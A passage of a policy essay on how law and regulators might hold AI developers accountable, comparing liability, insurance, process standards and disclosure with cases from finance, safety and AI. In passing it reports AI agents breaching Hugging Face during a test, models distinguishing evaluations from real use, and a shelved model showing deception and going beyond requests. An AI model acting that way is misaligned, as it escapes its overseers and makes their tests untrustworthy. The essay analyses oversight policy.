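ARI's use of two reviewers is the most promising of these ideas. If the reviewer chosen by the company consistently finds fewer problems than the one assigned by the government, the regulator has evidence of a bias that neither report alone would show. Using two reviewers would also cost roughly twice as much, and the field already has too few qualified reviewers. ARI accepts that a healthy market for reviewers may never emerge, so it would keep government examiners permanently.

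### Making developers pay for harm

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for damage however careful it had been, so no one would need to define adequate procedures. Paul Ohm compared OpenAI's agents to employees when discussing hacking, and the comparison also suggests a rule for damages. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, even if they supervised those staff well.

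The comparison isn't exact, because an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrongful, which can depend on what the employee knew or intended. Courts have no settled way to apply those ideas to software. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued that courts should take a simpler route and treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already makes companies strictly liable for damage from blasting with explosives.

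Even under strict liability, an injured party has to prove who caused the harm. Hugging Face could not have done this when it first disclosed its breach. A developer that kept poor logs or didn't disclose an incident might never face a claim, so strict liability could reward that behaviour unless the law also required developers to keep records and report incidents.

The next problem is that the harm may exceed what the company can pay. Shavell lists compulsory insurance as one remedy. In the earlier example of a developer with $2 billion in assets, full insurance at a fair price would make the $15 million precaution worthwhile, because the precaution would cut the yearly premium from $100 million to $50 million. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium stays the same and the incentive disappears. An insurer therefore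 needs much the same inspections as a regulator, though it may be more diligent about them because its own money is at stake.

Insurers also have little history to use in pricing coverage for a catastrophe caused by AI, and they will not cover unlimited losses. The American nuclear industry offers a partial model. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute to a pool. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at about that level. A similar pool would give AI developers a financial interest in each other's safety, but $16 billion would cover very little of the losses from a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

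Weil's most original proposal addresses harms that nobody could pay for or insure. Courts would charge developers for the risk of such harms in advance, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In a hypothetical example, a careless way of testing models carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $10 million, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a minor breach that does $1 million of damage. If courts added $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the minor breach occurred, the developer would expect to pay $10 million for the catastrophic risk, the same amount as the expected harm. It would then have the right incentive to reduce that risk, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

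Applied to the Hugging Face breach, this would let a court consider how much worse the breach could have been, as well as the cost of the clean-up. It works only if small accidents tend to come before large ones and have similar causes. American courts would also resist punitive damages this large. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are a thousand times the compensation. A legislature might have to create a separate civil penalty instead.

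The court would also need to know the probability of the catastrophe. If the chance were one in 100,000 rather than one in a million, the correct award would be $10 billion, five times what the developer in the example owns. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and a jury would have no good way to choose between them.

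## What process standards reward and what they hide

Nobody can yet calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so courts and regulators will mostly have to judge developers by their procedures. The cases from finance, data protection, industrial safety and AI give some idea of how well that works.

| Case | What the rule required | What came first | What decided it | What the standard missed |
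|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Controls reasonably designed to manage trading risk | A $460 million loss | The router had no automatic limits | Knight's own review had passed the controls without considering the router |
| Two Sigma | Written procedures and a yearly review | An employee's changes to trading models | Staff had known of the weakness for years | Clients could not see that the gap was open |
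| TD Bank | A programme reasonably designed to catch suspicious money | Three laundering networks | Most transactions went unmonitored | Some monitoring rules ran as written but could never raise an alert |
| LabMD | A reasonably designed security programme | A patient file left open to strangers | The court found the order too vague | No court decided whether the security was adequate |
| M.D. Anderson | A mechanism to encrypt patient data | Three lost or stolen devices | The hospital had a mechanism | The mechanism left thousands of computers unencrypted |
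| Facebook | Honest statements and a reasonably designed privacy programme | A consultancy obtained users' data | Facebook settled | Managers chose what the assessor tested |
| BP Texas City | Hazard analysis, maintenance and written procedures | An explosion that killed 15 people | Inspectors found 301 wilful violations | Staff had signed off on steps they had not taken |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Compliance with OpenAI's own framework | A watchdog's complaint | The state took no public action | OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy |
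| California v. OpenAI | No unfair or misleading practices and no public nuisance | The Hugging Face breach | Undecided | OpenAI's monitors were not running on the test |
| EU inquiries | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risk | Agents hacked outside organizations | Undecided | The law may not reach a careless test that no model escapes |

### Early warnings and late penalties

In nine of these ten cases, a public authority acted after something had gone wrong. The damage was not always clear, since nobody proved that strangers had misused the patient data from LabMD or M.D. Anderson. But the only dispute that began without an incident, over GPT-5.3-Codex, led to no public action. Process rules seem to be enforced mostly after harm, even though most of them don't require proof of it.

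The table probably exaggerates the pattern, because accidents get more attention than inspections. Regulators also find many faults early, as TD Bank's examiners did and as OSHA did when it returned to Texas City in 2009. But agencies tend to save their most serious penalties until after harm occurs, which greatly changes the incentives.

In the earlier example, a yearly fine of $16 million was enough to make a developer take a $15 million precaution, because inspectors were sure to notice if it was missing. If the regulator checks for the precaution only after an accident, and the chance of an accident is 1% a year, the expected fine falls to $160,000 a year and the developer will skip the precaution. The fine would have to be about $1.5 billion to have the same effect. A process standard enforced only after accidents therefore loses most of its advantage over a rule based on harm.

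### How a known outcome changes the verdict

When a regulator acts after an accident, it has to judge the company's procedures while knowing how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested how well people can do this by giving 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

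The students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They had all the relevant information the physician had, so the result should have made no difference. On average, they rated decisions that ended well 0.70 points higher than the same decisions when they ended badly. This may understate the bias, because each student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

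In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, who each saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. Ratings also differed by 0.75 points among the 44 people who said the outcome should not count, so knowing about the bias doesn't remove it.

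A judge or juror in California's case against OpenAI will know that the agents got into Hugging Face and will probably think worse of the test environment because of it. The bias also helps companies. A regulator reviewing a developer with no incidents is likely to think better of the same procedures, much as BP's executives took comfort from a low injury rate.

Baron and Hershey accepted that someone who doesn't know what a decision maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Outsiders are usually in that position with AI companies, so an accident is a good reason to open an investigation. Once investigators have the company's records, they should give the accident much less weight. One way to do this is to have some experts assess the procedures before they learn what happened, though that would be hard to arrange for an incident as well known as the Hugging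 Face breach.

### Whether compulsory planning changes what companies do

These biases would matter less if process rules reliably made companies safer. The best evidence that they can comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production and write their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The states did not set limits or specify equipment, so these laws were fairly pure process standards.

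Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used several years of records from just over 31,000 factories to compare plants in those states with plants elsewhere. Plants under the planning laws cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which studied state programmes and a 1990 federal law, also found strong evidence of an effect. The factories reported their own releases, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, but the evidence that compulsory planning can change conduct is reasonably good.

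The evidence on corporate compliance programmes is much worse. American sentencing guidelines allowed a lighter sentence for a convicted company if its programme was "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced", and failing to prevent the offence did not by itself disqualify the programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found only three large studies of whether the recommended programmes reduce crime, and none supported the idea that they do. One compared the codes of conduct of 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies had taken against the companies between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship.

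The most recent of the three looked at OSHA violations. Companies with more of the recommended features had no fewer violations overall, and had more wilful and repeat ones. The researchers suspected that some managers used the programmes to hide their own involvement or limit the company's liability. Part of the result could have a more innocent explanation, because whether a violation counts as wilful depends largely on what the employer knew, and a company with a good programme knows more about its hazards. Dangerous businesses may also adopt more elaborate programmes.

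Krawiec's explanation is that the visible signs of an effective programme are "easily mimicked", while courts find it hard to tell whether a programme works. The sociologist Lauren Edelman had described a similar process in employment law. Discrimination statutes were vague about what employers had to do, so employers set up grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, and judges came to accept these as signs of fair treatment. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. They were most likely to defer when ruling on something they could not observe directly.

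This result is worrying for AI, because judges will rarely be able to observe how carefully a company tested a model. The difference between the two bodies of evidence suggests that measured outcomes and a financial incentive might help. Factories had to report how many pounds of each chemical they released, so the figures would show if a plan had achieved nothing. Waste also costs money, and a manager who has to look for it may find savings. A code of ethics usually has no such figure, and the people it is meant to restrain may profit from breaking it.

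AI developers' procedures resemble both. A developer that has never considered monitoring its evaluations might gain a lot from having to write a plan. A developer that knows its safeguards are weak but wants to release before a competitor has a motive to produce the paperwork and carry on, as TD Bank did. The state could make this harder by requiring figures with the plan, such as the number of times testers got past each safeguard.

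### People who answer for their methods and people who answer for results

Psychologists have studied a similar choice in individuals by comparing people who must justify how they reached a decision with people who answer only for the result. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) reviewed this research in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* and found that laboratory experiments tend to favour process accountability. For example, people who expect to explain their reasoning give better-calibrated probabilities and are less inclined to keep putting money into a failing project.

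The advantage may not carry over to companies, however. Experimenters usually don't tell participants which methods they want to see, so a participant who wants to be safe has to think broadly. Employees generally know the official procedure, and Patil and colleagues warn that they may just conform to it, even if it is poor.

The laboratory results are also uneven. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgements on relatively simple tasks but not on more complex ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) describes two experiments. In one, 144 people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. In the other,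 110 people did an easier kind of task. Some participants had to explain a random selection of their answers. In both experiments this changed neither their accuracy nor their method, though it made them less confident in the answers they had to explain.

The most realistic experiment lasted ten months. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, recruited 1,850 people to forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone received the same training and was then randomly assigned to be scored on accuracy alone, on the quality of their process alone, or on both equally.

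Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to evidence. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of each person's written reasoning. Chang and colleagues measured the error of each group's averaged forecasts on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| What forecasters answered for | Average error | Roughly equivalent to giving the right answer this probability on every two-way question |
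|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |
| Both | 0.30 | 61% |
| Results | 0.28 | 63% |

Forecasters held accountable for results were more accurate than those held accountable for process, and their lead grew over the life of each question. The process group shared knowledge better, because other forecasters improved more after reading its explanations. Forecasters held accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the results group.

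This is decent evidence for combining the two kinds of standard, but only where results arrive often. The forecasters who were judged on results received a score about three times a month, whereas an AI developer may never find out whether its estimate of a catastrophic risk was right. The process score could also be raised without better reasoning, since someone can add links to a forecast without thinking any harder. Chang and colleagues did not tell participants exactly which habits they were counting, but a regulator usually has to publish its rules.

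### What a clean record proves

When disasters are rare, years can pass without one by which to judge developers. Suppose five developers go three years without a disaster, which makes 15 developer-years. If each had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, the chance of this clean record would be 0.98 to the 15th power, or 74%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 98.5%. The record is therefore only 1.3 times as likely at the lower risk, although the higher risk is twenty times as great. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should now put the probability of the lower one at only 57%.

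At 95% confidence, the record rules out only yearly risks above about 18%. Ruling out a 2% yearly risk at the same confidence would take about 148 clean developer-years, or roughly thirty years for five developers.

A single disaster would be far stronger evidence. The chance of at least one disaster in 15 developer-years is 26% at the higher risk and 1.5% at the lower, so a disaster would favour the higher figure by more than 17 to 1. This partly justifies regulators who pay more attention after an accident, but getting such strong evidence would require the kind of event the public most wants to avoid.

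The calculation overstates how much a clean record shows, because it assumes that the risk stays constant and that each developer's risk is independent of the others'. Developers release more capable models every year, so three incident-free years with weaker models are poor evidence about the next year. They also use similar methods, and may share a weakness that hasn't yet caused trouble for any of them.

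Near misses provide much more information than disasters. Suppose they are 100 times as common. Over the same 15 developer-years, the higher risk would produce about 30 near misses and the lower risk one or two, a clear difference. The ratio of 100 is invented, and the real ratio would vary between companies. The count also depends on each developer noticing and recording them, so a developer with poor monitoring could look safer than a careful one.

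Test results can be falsely reassuring too. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. A developer might run every evaluation in its framework on time, get good results, and still have a dangerous model. Someone who checked only whether the tests took place would report full compliance.

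### Cautious decisions that leave nothing to count

Releasing a dangerous model usually causes no incident, so a reckless company will usually have the same safety record as a cautious one that held its model back. If a release has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, the two records will match 98% of the time, and the reckless company will also have the revenue from its model. An outcome standard gives the cautious company no credit for holding back, but a process standard can, as long as someone can check what the company decided and why.

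On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. The week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions.

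In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Outsiders would not have seen this training run. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

| | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's next training run |
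|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can confirm | OpenAI had announced a delay, and customers did not get the model | Anthropic has announced a delay |
| What they have to take on trust | How badly the model did, what the bar was, and whether OpenAI set it before the tests | When the run would otherwise have started, and whether it would have been ready |
| What records could settle it | The written bar and the test results, both with dates | Earlier schedules, and logs of computing use until January |

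OpenAI's decision is the easier of the two to credit because it had a visible commercial cost. But Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" gives no indication of how high the bar is. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to be more accountable. The safety reasons may still be true, but the timing is a reason to want the test results. A skeptic could also suspect that Anthropic's run was late for an ordinary reason, such as a chip shortage, and no public information would settle the question.

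Disclosure rules reveal little about models that companies shelve. SB 53 and the EU's Code tie their main reports on a model to its release, so a company that shelves a model may have less to disclose about it than one that releases it. California could learn something from the summaries of internal risk that developers send it, but the public would not.

A developer's most responsible decisions are currently among the hardest for outsiders to verify. Developers could make a decision to withhold a model easier to check by giving an auditor or regulator the release criteria before testing begins and the results afterwards. The auditor could then confirm that the model had failed to meet those criteria without revealing dangerous details, and could also tell if a company had loosened its criteria after seeing the results.

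### The incentive not to look

Records like these can also be used against the company that keeps them, as OpenAI's own reports may be in California's lawsuit. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to write less down or, worse, to stop looking for problems.

Following that advice can save a company money. Suppose a company suspects that its systems have a fault that would cost $20 million to repair. If it never investigates, it expects a 5% chance of a $100 million penalty, or $5 million on average. If it confirms the fault and does nothing, the penalty rises to $500 million because the company knew, and the expected cost rises to $25 million. The company would then rather spend $20 million on the repair. The repair is good for everyone else, but it leaves the company $15 million worse off than if it had never investigated.

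Some evidence suggests that companies and their staff respond to such pressures. Examples include the fear of reporting incidents at Texas City and the pressure Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic, although he did not think it had distorted the company's judgements. TD Bank decided to do no specific work on the customers it had never scored for risk, but this is weaker evidence because its reasons seem to have been mostly money and competing projects.

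There is also evidence on the other side. Knight's failure to notice its fault did not protect it, and M.D. Anderson won in court despite its candid risk assessments. Anthropic published its own missed deadline and weak evaluations. OpenAI released a long technical report on the Hugging Face breach while attorneys general were already asking questions. The factories Bennear studied are perhaps the most encouraging case, because the planning laws made them examine their own pollution and they then reduced it.

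None of this shows how often companies avoid looking, which would be very hard to find out because an investigation that never happened leaves few records. The evidence does suggest that the effect depends on how the law treats ignorance. In the example, a penalty for failing to investigate would change the company's choice if it raised the expected cost of not looking by more than $15 million plus the price of the investigation. The penalty would also have to apply to shallow reviews.

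The authorities can also reduce penalties for those who admit a fault, as they did with TD Bank's fine. American aviation goes further by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't enforce flight rules. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

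A similar scheme for AI developers could collect reports of near misses, which are much more informative than a clean record. Unlike most pilots' reports, a developer's report may concern a fault that persists for years afterward, so the scheme would need a time limit on protection. Two Sigma could have reported its weakness in March 2019, claimed protection and still left it unfixed until 2023. If protection lapsed after a fixed period without a repair, a company could look for faults without much fear but could not safely ignore what it found.
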